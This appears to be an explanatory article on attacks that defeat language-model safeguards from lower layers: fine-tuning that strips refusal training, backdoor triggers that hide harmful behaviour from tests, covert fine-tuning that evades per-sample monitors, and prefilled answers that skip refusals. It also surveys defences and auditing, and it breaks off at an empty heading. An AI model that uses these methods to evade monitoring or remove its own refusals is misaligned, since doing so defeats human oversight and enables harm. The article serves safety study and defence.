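# Attacks on AI safeguards from a lower layer of the system

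## The layers of a language model system and attacks from below

A layer-below attack defeats a protection by acting on a level of the system beneath the one where the protection works. The term comes from computer security, where a common example is a private file on a shared computer. On a Unix system, every file has a short record of who may read, change or run it. When a program tries to open the file, the operating system checks that record against the identity of the user who started the program, and returns an error if the user lacks permission. But the file is also stored as bits on a disk, and Unix presents the disk itself as another file. If an administrator mistakenly leaves the disk's file readable by everyone, any user can copy the raw bits, work out where each document begins and ends, and reconstruct documents they have no permission to open. The permission check works correctly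 throughout, but the user bypasses it by reading the disk directly. *Foundations of Computer Security*, by lecturers at the University of Milan, gives this example along with that of data recovery tools, which do the same thing for legitimate reasons. To prevent the attack, the administrator has to protect the lower layer by giving the disk's file to the all-powerful root account and denying access to everyone else, as UWE's *Device Access*, a guide to Unix administration, recommends.

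Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have safeguards meant to stop them from giving harmful help, for example with building a weapon. Developers train models to decline such requests and run separate filters on the models' inputs and outputs. Most of these safeguards work at the level of the conversation. The layers below it are the numbers that make up the model, the calculations it performs on each piece of text, and the procedure that turns those calculations into words. Some people can access these layers too. A person who can retrain a model, or write the first words of its answer, may get harmful help without having to find a request that gets past the safeguards.

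### Layers in computer security

Engineers build computers as a stack of layers, each hiding how the one below it works. The processor offers a set of instructions, the operating system uses those to offer files and programs, and a compiler turns a readable programming language into instructions the machine can run. A programmer can therefore usually tell what an application does from its source code alone. But Piessens (2020) argued in *Security across abstraction layers* that many security problems make sense only to someone who knows how several layers are implemented, because an attacker may exploit details that the upper layer was designed to hide.

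The opening page of that paper lists four families of layer-below attack. Memory corruption attacks take over programs written in languages such as C by exploiting how the compiler, operating system and hardware lay out data. Side-channel attacks recover secrets from physical traces of a computation, such as the time it takes. Attacks on cryptographic protocols exploit mistakes in the code that implements them. In software-based fault injection, malicious code pushes hardware outside its safe operating conditions until the stored data changes. In *Reflections on security by design*, Askarov (2025) reproduced this page for a lecture and added that a threat model, which describes who the attacker is and what they can do, should include the attacker's position in the stack. It should also distinguish an attacker who sees only a program's inputs and outputs from one who also sees its intermediate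 steps.

In *Reference Monitors*, a set of slides for the textbook *Computer Security*, Gollmann warns that a layer beneath a security mechanism can compromise it. Two of the textbook's design questions follow from this. One, as quoted in *Principles of Security*, an online course from Middle East Technical University (METU), is "In which layer of the computer system should a security mechanism be placed?" The other is how to keep an attacker out of the layer below the mechanism. Software often can't do this. In METU's example, a thief with physical access to a computer reads the hard disk directly, so even a sophisticated login screen doesn't help and the defender needs a locked room.

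For every protection, the Milan lecturers draw a security perimeter around the parts of the system that can disable it. Parts outside the perimeter can break without harming the protection. For file permissions, the perimeter includes the disk, the backup tapes and the operating system's own code, as well as the program that performs the check.

Raw disk access breaks the rule of complete mediation, one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* states the rule in its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They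 also concluded that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed.

### The path of a request

A request to a commercial language model passes through eight stages before an answer comes back.

Members of the public type text into a web page or an app, while developers' programs send the same kind of text through an API (application programming interface), which the provider offers for software. In either case, the provider can usually link a request to an account, count the account's requests and close the account.

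The text next goes to an input filter, a separate program that scores it for signs of a harmful request. The filter is often a smaller language model trained for the purpose. Depending on the score, the provider may block the request, let it through or flag the account for review.

The provider's software then puts the conversation into a fixed format, because a language model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The software joins the operator's standing instructions, the earlier turns and the new message, and inserts special markers to show whose turn each part is. The last marker opens the model's own turn. The model can tell who wrote what only from these markers and the text itself, so the format is a rather weak way to identify the source of a request.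 If the caller places text after the last marker, the model continues from that text as though it had written it. Developers call such text a prefill.

The system then runs the sequence through the weights, the numbers that make up the model. A large model has many billions of them. Training sets their values, which stay fixed while the model serves requests and are usually the same for every customer.

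The computer uses the tokens and the weights to calculate activations, the intermediate numbers in the model's computation. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a series of processing blocks, often several dozen. Each block mixes in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result. Different texts produce different activations, even when users share the same weights.

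At the end of the last block the model produces logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts them into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, sets how far the choice may stray from the favourite. A low temperature concentrates nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out.

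A short piece of ordinary software then chooses one token, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the sequence. The model calculates new logits for the longer sequence, the software chooses the next token, and the cycle repeats until a marker ends the turn. A 500-token answer takes 500 cycles. Many current models generate reasoning in the same way before the answer, and the provider may hide that reasoning.

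Finally, an output filter checks the text, either as the model generates it or once it is complete, and the user sees what the filter lets through.

This stack is less tidy than the one in Piessens's paper, because a request enters and leaves at the top, and because many filters are themselves language models with their own weights. One layer is below another if the other relies on it. The words on the screen depend on the tokens drawn, the draw depends on the logits, the logits depend on the activations, and the activations depend on the weights and the formatted text.

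### What refusal training relies on

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In its simplest form, developers collect such requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and adjust the weights until the model gives refusals a high probability. Other versions have the model produce several answers and reward it for the better ones. Either way, training changes the weights, but the protection it gives is a learned behavior in conversation. When a sequence contains a harmful request and the model's turn begins, the model assigns high logits to tokens that start a refusal.

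File permissions have the same odd structure. The record that forbids reading a file is stored on the disk, where someone with raw access can ignore or alter it. Gollmann points out that an attacker can also modify the operating system, which decides who may open a file, so a designer who set out to protect documents must now protect the operating system too. He writes, "Whatever your initial concern was, you are now facing an integrity problem." A model's refusals have this problem whenever somebody else can change its weights.

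Refusal training depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system. It assumes that the weights in use are the ones training produced, that the conversation arrives in the expected format, and that the model writes its own answer from the first token. It also assumes that nobody alters the activations as they pass from block to block, and that each token is drawn from the model's logits in the usual way. Someone who chooses the tokens directly can pass over the refusal and pick a less likely continuation. These assumptions all hold when a person types into a chat window, but none is guaranteed when a person runs the model on their own machine.

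Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely, but by itself it does not make the answer impossible. The formula for token probabilities uses an exponential, which is never zero, so every token keeps some chance of being chosen unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones.

Input and output filters rest on different assumptions. They do not depend on how the weights were produced, and a well-placed output filter can catch harmful text from a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. But a filter protects only if somebody runs it, and only if everything that leaves the system passes through it in a form it can evaluate. Access to token probabilities, for example, exposes information that a text-only filter does not check.

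### Four kinds of access

The layers an attacker can reach depend mostly on what the provider has given or sold them. The table shows the usual pattern for four kinds of people, though the details vary between providers and change over time.

| Who | Layers they can change | Layers they can read |
|---|---|---|
| Chat user | The text of their own messages | The answer, after the output filter |
| API developer | Nearly everything in the formatted conversation, including standing instructions and earlier turns; with some providers, the opening of the answer and some settings for the choice of token | The answer; with some providers, the probabilities of the likeliest tokens |
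| Fine-tuning customer | What an API developer can change, and also the weights, indirectly, through training examples the provider accepts | What an API developer can read, and progress figures from the training |
| Holder of the weights | Conversation format, weights, activations, logits and choice of token, and whether any filter runs at all | All of the same layers |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, and several companies sell it as a service so that customers can adapt a model to their own work. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms it is maintenance, one of the occasions on which they wanted checks to continue. The customer changes the weights without ever seeing them. An API developer who receives token probabilities, by contrast, can read a lower layer but can't change it directly. A defender who considers only what outsiders can alter will miss this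 read access.

The last row includes the provider's own staff, a thief who has copied the files, and, for an open-weight model, everyone, since anyone can download and run its weights. They are all in the same position as the holder of a backup tape in the Milan lecturers' example. Whoever has the tape has all the data on it, regardless of the computer's access rules, so the only protection is to lock the tape away, which is impossible for weights that have been published.

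Askarov observes that security against a strong attacker usually implies security against a weaker one, with some exceptions. Testing a language model by sending harmful requests through a chat window gives evidence about the first row of the table but very little about the other three. Such a test therefore gives little support to the tempting reverse inference, that a model secure against a weak attacker is also secure against a stronger one.

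### How a layer-below attack differs from a jailbreak

Most public discussion of model safety concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model complies with a request it would normally refuse. The wording may disguise the request, place it in a story or argue for it. An ordinary jailbreak is entered as a prompt, like any other request. The filters check it and the model processes it with its training intact, but the safeguards wrongly allow it. A layer-below attack may instead bypass a safeguard or alter the part of the system that implements it.

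The distinction matters because the two kinds of attack need different fixes. A developer who learns of a new jailbreak may be able to fix it by training the model on similar prompts or training a filter to recognise them. Training on prompts does much less against an attacker who can retrain the model afterwards. To stop that attacker, the defender has to block access to the lower layer, monitor activity on it, or add a control the attacker cannot reach.

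Some attacks are hard to classify by layer. An attacker may use the weights of an open model to search for a string of text that gets past its refusals, then send the string to a different company's chatbot. The preparation needed access to a lower layer, but the chatbot receives only a prompt, so for that company it is a jailbreak. Researchers also define jailbreaks differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) counts changes to the way tokens are chosen and to the operator's instructions as jailbreaks, and separates out only attacks that need the weights or a fine-tuning service. In a classification by layer, changing the way tokens are chosen is an attack from below because it acts beneath the conversation.

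### Attack success rate

Studies of both kinds of attack report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts successful requests rather than individual attacks. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 50 requests, and 20 of the requests yield at least one harmful answer, the rate is 40%, even if most of the 500 attempts failed.

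An attack's measured success rate can depend on how the answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and scored the answers with three judges. The first searched for stock phrases of refusal and counted any answer without them as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a language model, Qwen3, told to assess whether the answer refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. Attacks that translated the request into another language scored 96.0% with the phrase search, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with Qwen3. When the researchers read the final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 of the 50 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

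The judges differ in more than strictness. An attack built on a fictional story scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to check their judges against, so their study shows that the judges disagree but not which was right, except where somebody read the answers.

Even a judge with a known accuracy can mislead. Let α be the true rate of success for a single attempt. A judge recognises some share of the real successes, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly passes some share of the failures, its false positive rate (FPR). Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is then

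TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems (α = 0.5), and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the measured attack success rate is 46% on the first system and 60% on the second. This would happen if the judge correctly identified 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 16% of failed attacks as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

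The number of attempts matters as much. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, with no improvement in the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and another scored 31%. The new attack had kept the best of 392 answers to each request, while the other had produced only one. When the researchers repeated the new attack's experiment, a single answer succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings tried. Most of the apparent gain came from drawing many varied answers and keeping the best.

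Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect without an attack. They sent each of their 50 requests, unaltered, to the chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. With one answer per request, none of the three judges recorded a success. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100% according to the phrase search, 50% according to Qwen3, and about 42% according to one author's informal reading. Some of the successes were incoherent text, and the model is small and dated. Still, the result is consistent with the probability formula, under which a model that is likely to refuse a request may still answer it on another try. An attack's success rate therefore needs a baseline, the rate for unaltered requests with the same judge and number of tries.

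Comparisons between jailbreaks and layer-below attacks need even more care. Chouldechova and colleagues leave attacks through weights and fine-tuning services out of their framework because these require a different experimental setup. After such an attack, the system under test is no longer the one the provider offers to the public. A fine-tuning success rate measures what a customer can turn a model into, while a jailbreak success rate measures how the provider's own product responds. A higher rate for one therefore does not by itself show that it is the greater danger.

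## Fine-tuning services and refusal training

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the desired answer. The provider trains its model on the file and gives the customer access to the result. A retailer might upload a few hundred of its best replies to complaints so that the model learns their style. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* gives a minimum of ten examples and says that improvements tend to appear with 50 to 100.

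The service gives customers a way to change the layer that stores the model's refusals. Let θ stand for the weights. For each example i, let s_i be the operator's standing instructions, u_i the user's message and a_i the desired answer. Training looks for a change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

−Σ_i log p(a_i | s_i, u_i; θ + Δθ),

where p is the probability that the changed model gives to the desired answer. The computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect this total, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for keeping its earlier behaviour. If the examples favour answering over refusing, refusals become less likely. They may also become less likely when the examples have nothing to do with harmful requests, because the same weights serve many purposes.

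A little fine-tuning can be enough to undo refusal training because the customer doesn't have to teach the model anything new. The model usually learned the relevant information from its original training text, and refusal training made it less likely to use that information but didn't remove it.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little fine-tuning it took to undo refusal training. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could reach only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the smallest chat version of Llama 2, whose weights they had downloaded. Their test set had 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and did not overlap with the training examples. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, using the usage policy, the instruction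 and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate, a form of attack success rate, was the share of answers that scored 5.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, and its harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With 100 examples, the rate was 91.8%. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and 80.0% with 100. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to teach these models to refuse, and the researchers concluded that refusal training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. OpenAI's checks at the time did not stop any of the GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning jobs. The researchers told the company about their results before publishing them.

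Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, the kind an honest customer might use. With one such collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. (GPT-3.5 Turbo started higher here because the standing instructions were different.) They suggest two explanations. The model may forget some of its refusal training as it learns the new task, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with its tendency to refuse. The customer may not notice the change. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot for schools, for example, could easily assume that the original refusals still work and test only whether the chatbot teaches well.

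Both models are now old, but later work has found the same weakness in newer ones. *No, of Course I Can!* reports that fine-tuning defeated safeguards on production models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI paid a bounty for the finding, and Anthropic acknowledged it as a vulnerability. Microsoft (2026) found that a very small amount of training shifted the safety behaviour of 15 open-weight models.

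Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran a range of published attacks and defences under the same conditions. An attack's effectiveness depended heavily on the model but did not rise steadily with the model's size, and some attacks that had worked on earlier models had less effect on recent ones. But they too found that entirely benign examples could weaken a model's safety training. The 88.8% figure therefore describes one model in 2023, and a provider would need to measure the effect on its own models.

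A company avoids some risks by keeping its model's weights secret, but offering a fine-tuning service brings back some of those risks. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded in a policy brief on the 2023 results that these services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may still represent them differently from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. In these models, benign fine-tuning weakened the internal signal connected with refusing but left the signal for harmfulness in place. That signal is "linearly decodable", meaning that a weighted sum of the model's activations is enough to tell harmful requests from harmless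 ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals. On this view, refusals are easy to lose because they depend on a fragile connection, but they are also fairly easy to restore because the harmfulness signal remains.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* by comparing the losses of six models before and after fine-tuning. Loss is high when a model assigns a text low probability. On harmful material, the two sets of losses had a correlation of at least 0.77, and above 0.99 for four of the models, while on ordinary material the correlation was never higher than 0.55. The researchers infer that fine-tuning leaves the model's safety behaviour largely intact but shifts it to a less influential place. The correlation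 alone is weak evidence for this, because it would be a perfect 1 even if fine-tuning had lowered the loss on every harmful text by the same amount, making the model more likely to produce all of them.

### Screening the uploaded data

A provider can check a fine-tuning job before, during and after training. Before training, it can screen the customer's file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how this works on Azure, the company's cloud service, where customers can fine-tune OpenAI's models. Software scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer receives a list of the categories involved.

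Screening can stop an openly harmful file before it affects any weights, provided the classifier is good enough. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools of the time on their 100 harmful examples. The tools flagged between 4% and 17% of the instructions, and between 17% and 27% of the answers. GPT-4, using the same scoring guide as in the main experiment, flagged all 100. But Qi and colleagues also wrote a small set of examples with no openly harmful content. Fine-tuning on these removed most of both models' refusals, and neither GPT-4 nor the three moderation tools flagged any of them.

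Better classifiers don't fully solve this problem because they screen the content of the training text, and harmless text can still change the weights in ways that weaken refusals. In 2023, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with no hidden harmful content had this effect. A screen that rejected such instructions would have to reject much of what honest customers upload.

Screening already turns away some legitimate work. Ayala (2025) asked in a post on Microsoft's support forum (*RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*) about a job that had failed because its data contained violent content. The organisation running the job was building a classifier and said it needed the flagged examples. It already had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but according to Microsoft's documentation, customers cannot change the thresholds for fine-tuning checks.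 Screening also requires the provider to inspect data that customers may regard as private or commercially sensitive, as Qi and colleagues note.

### Training methods that preserve refusals

The provider runs the training, so it can alter the procedure without knowing which examples are harmful. The simplest method is to mix in examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. When they trained on the ordinary instructions instead, adding 500 refusal examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%.

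Other methods prepare the model before any customer data arrives. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combined two of them, Vaccine and Booster. During refusal training, Vaccine pushes the model's activations slightly in the direction that most disrupts its refusals. The model must learn to refuse despite the push, which should help it keep refusing when later fine-tuning shifts the activations.

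Booster simulates the attack itself. The computer first works out g_h, the gradient on a set of harmful examples. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. The computer then takes a small trial step that makes harmful answers more likely, and works out the gradient again at the new position, giving g̃_h. Finally it undoes the trial step and updates the model using

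g = g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h),

where g_s is the gradient from ordinary refusal training and λ sets the strength of the defence. The difference in brackets is large where a small harmful step would make rapid progress. Adding it steers the weights towards a region where harmful training makes slower progress. Each step of the combined method takes roughly four times as much computation as normal, but the provider pays this cost only once, and customers can use the service as before.

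A provider that protects a model before fine-tuning doesn't know how much training will follow. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tested defences against continued training on a mixture of benign and harmful examples. Some existing methods had failed by the fifth pass through the data, while the paper's own method held for all 50 passes. *Antibody* (2026), which adds protection before and during the customer's training, reports that larger customer datasets improved results on the customer's task but reduced safety.

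Defences can also make the service less useful to honest customers. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that plain fine-tuning on school-level maths problems substantially reduced safety, though by less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. The paper's defence, which limits how training can alter the model's internal representations, preserved much more of the refusal behaviour. But in one comparison, accuracy on the maths problems was 63.5% with the defence and 72.5% with plain fine-tuning, and accuracy on a collection of general instructions was 74.0% with the defence and 80.2% with plain fine-tuning.

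Another option is to let the customer's training run normally and repair the model afterwards. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes this approach as treating fine-tuning as reversible damage. Bach and colleagues developed a method of this kind. It looks for a change in the weights that makes harmful answers less likely while barely affecting the customer's task. The basic update is

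Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm.

Here ∇L_harm is the direction that most quickly raises the loss on harmful answers, and H describes how sharply the loss on ordinary tasks curves as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks the update in directions where the customer's task is sensitive and allows larger changes elsewhere. A large model has too many weights for an exact calculation, so the researchers approximate H and apply the method only to the small set of weights added and trained during fine-tuning.

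The researchers tested the repair method on three models that they had fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. An automated classifier and human reviewers judged the responses to 382 harmful requests. After the repair, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 3.0% of the requests and Qwen 2.5 7B to 1.5%. With SaLoRA, an existing defence that constrains the training, the rates were 8.1% and 3.4%. Because the training data was ordinary, these figures measure how well the method repairs accidental damage, and are weaker evidence of how well it would work against a customer who is trying to remove the refusals.

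Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. A provider that prepares a model in advance may therefore still need to check it later.

### Testing the finished model

The provider can test a fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. OpenAI tests these models in 13 categories, such as illicit advice, threatening harassment and instructions for self-harm. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and refuses to deploy it if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate.

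These tests measure the model's behaviour directly, so they can catch damage from harmless-looking data that screening would miss. They help honest customers for the same reason, and Microsoft's 2026 report advises anyone adapting a model to run safety tests alongside the usual performance tests.

However, a test covers only the requests it includes. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave badly only when a request contained a secret trigger. On the standard test its harmfulness rate was 4.2%, not far from the original model's 1.8%. When they added the trigger to the same requests, the rate was 63.3%. A provider that doesn't know the trigger has little chance of finding it by sending more ordinary requests. The training file may contain clues, but an automatic test that examines only the finished model misses them.

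### The limits of checking samples one at a time

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues that one common type of check has a limit that no improvement to providers' classifiers or tests can remove. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, call it pointwise detection. A pointwise detector judges each training example, or each later conversation with the finished model, on its own.

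The argument assumes that providers allow some requests that contain harmful text, as long as the request itself is legitimate. For example, a moderator may ask a model to classify a threatening message, or a researcher may ask for a translation of extremist propaganda. The argument also assumes that a model can word its answer to a given request in several equally natural ways, and that similar variations appear across many requests. This second assumption holds for nearly any model that samples its tokens randomly.

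When several answers are equally acceptable, a model's choice among them can carry information. A customer can fine-tune the model to make that choice so that a pattern across many innocent answers has a meaning only the customer knows. Each training example and each later conversation is then a permitted request with a normal answer that the original model could have produced. A pointwise detector, which judges each sample separately, has to treat identical samples identically, so it can't block the attacker's exchanges without also blocking the same exchanges from honest customers. Making the detector more accurate doesn't help, because the individual samples contain nothing to detect.

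Davies and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune models that answered prohibited multiple-choice questions while mostly evading both OpenAI's screening and the researchers' own stricter monitors.

The argument assumes that the provider accepts some requests containing harmful text. A provider could avoid the argument by refusing all such requests, but that would rule out moderation and many kinds of research. The organisation that complained to Microsoft about its classifier faced much this problem. Banning harmful text from training files alone would not be enough, because the argument depends on harmful text only in the customer's requests to the finished model.

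The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. The experiments used multiple-choice questions, although the researchers explain how the approach could extend to free-form answers. They doubt that this is the most practical attack available. More importantly, the argument applies only to detectors that judge one sample at a time. The harmful pattern exists across the whole collection, so a detector that compared many samples might find it.

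Davies and colleagues leave open how well searching training files for the attack's pattern would work. The files can be very large, and the relevant conversations may be scattered among many unrelated ones. Their preliminary experiments suggest that an attacker could also make the pattern harder to find. They did not evaluate several other defences, including training methods that resist harmful fine-tuning, tests of the finished model and detectors that read its activations.

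Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system should check every access assumes that each access is either authorised or not. Here every access is authorised, and the harm comes from combining them. Davies and colleagues call this a diffuse threat and expect it to favour attackers, because detecting it requires expensive audits that are prone to false alarms.

### Auditing a whole job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to audit the whole fine-tuning job. The auditor has access to the training file and to the model before and after fine-tuning. It can read individual examples, request a summary of the entire file, question both versions of the model, run code and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It can also adapt that test to what it finds in the file, for instance by writing the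 questions in a secret code that the training data seems to teach. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers built eight malicious models using attacks from earlier research, all of which had passed OpenAI's checks, and five honest ones. They ran 20 audits of each model with each combination of tools. The table shows how often audits of malicious models raised an alarm, at three rates of false alarms on honest models.

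| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Training file and questions, one audit | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training file and questions, ten audits and a final review | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

With all tools and a 1% false alarm rate, the auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. Combining the tools helps because the auditor can use the training file to decide which questions to ask, then use the model's answers to confirm or rule out a suspicion. But the five honest models received only 100 audits with each set of tools, so a 1% false alarm rate is a single false alarm. If the auditor may raise no false alarms, its detection rate with all tools falls from 56.2% to 6.2%. Pooling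 ten audits gave much steadier results but cost more.

If 10 out of 10,000 jobs were malicious, an auditor with the best of these results, a 56.2% detection rate with 1% false alarms, would catch about six of them and flag about 100 honest customers. Such an auditor could help decide which jobs a person should review, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting customers automatically. The eight attacks also did not include the one Davies and colleagues designed, so the study does not show whether an auditor could find a pattern of that kind.

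### Refusals and harmful answers

Some of the auditor's false alarms had a reasonable basis. One of the honest models had learned Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. But Egler and colleagues found that its answers to them were not particularly helpful or coherent. Counting refusals would show a loss of safety in this model, though measuring usable harmful content might show hardly any. Nguyen and colleagues' three judges disagreed about jailbreaks for much the same reason.

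The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. Akram and colleagues applied several defences to Llama 2, fine-tuned each version on data that included harmful examples, and measured how often it refused and how harmful OpenAI's moderation tool rated its answers. Combining two of the defences, Vaccine and Booster, gave the lowest harmfulness score (0.315), but Booster alone gave the highest refusal rate (50%).

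Akram and colleagues used only ten prompts and one training run for each defence, so a refusal rate of 50% means five refusals. They present the trade-off as a pattern that needs a larger test. The trade-off is still a good reason to report both measures, because a drop in refusals may overstate what an attacker gained if the answers are useless, and a high refusal rate doesn't measure how harmful the remaining answers are.

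### OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the self-serve version of its fine-tuning service in stages. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used it have not been able to create fine-tuning jobs. On 2 July, the company also blocked new jobs from organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose access to new jobs on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will retire versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

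OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company said that its newer models were much better at following instructions and formats and that prompting was now cheaper and faster, so it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning."

Other companies have continued to offer fine-tuning. Sawers reported in May 2026 that customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft had announced its plans in February, before OpenAI's notice. Existing customers would be able to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026, and training for the GPT-4.1 family would continue until the base models retired (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post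 on a Microsoft blog). Anyone with suitable hardware can also fine-tune an open-weight model without a provider checking the data or the result.

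## Prefilled answers and refusals that depend on the first words

An attacker can sometimes get past refusal training by writing the opening words of the model's answer, called a prefill, and having the model continue from them. The attacker doesn't need to change the model's weights or disguise the request.

### Legitimate uses of prefill

Developers have used prefill mainly to control the form of an answer. A program may need its data in JSON, a format that software can read, and a friendly opening sentence from the model can break the program. If the developer supplies the opening bracket, the model continues with the data. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide to earlier Claude models, recommended prefill for controlling the output format, skipping introductions and keeping a model in character during role-play.

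Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists several other uses of prefilling, including resuming an interrupted answer and avoiding unnecessary refusals. An honest developer who prefills an answer to avoid a refusal does much the same thing as an attacker. The prefilled opening may lead a model to answer a harmless request it would otherwise decline, and it can do the same with a harmful request.

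### How a fixed opening skips a refusal

Let x be the formatted conversation, up to and including the marker that opens the model's turn, and let y_1, y_2 and so on be the tokens of the answer. The model gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the conversation and on all the earlier tokens of the answer:

P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

Normally the software draws every token from these probabilities, starting with y_1. With a prefill, the caller fixes the first k tokens as ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k. The first token that the software draws is then y_{k+1}, from

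P(y_{k+1} | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k).

The probabilities that the model would have given to the first k tokens no longer matter, and refusal training may have done most of its work on those. The chance of a harmful answer is the chance that the answer opens in a compliant way, multiplied by the chance that the model carries on from there:

P(answer | x) = P(opening | x) × P(rest | x, opening).

Suppose training has cut the chance that a model starts its answer by complying to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that it continues into a harmful answer after such an opening is still 90%. Someone who types the request into a chat window then has roughly a 1 in 111,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, while someone who can supply the opening has a 90% chance.

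Qi, who led the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, described this weakness with Panda and colleagues in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). They argued that safety training is shallow, meaning that the first few tokens of an answer determine whether the model refuses, and that attacks which get past those tokens tend to succeed. A likely cause is that ordinary refusal training pairs each harmful request with an answer that refuses from its first word, so the model gets plenty of practice at starting a refusal and hardly any at stopping partway through a harmful answer. As a fix, they proposed training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

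### Tests on open-weight models

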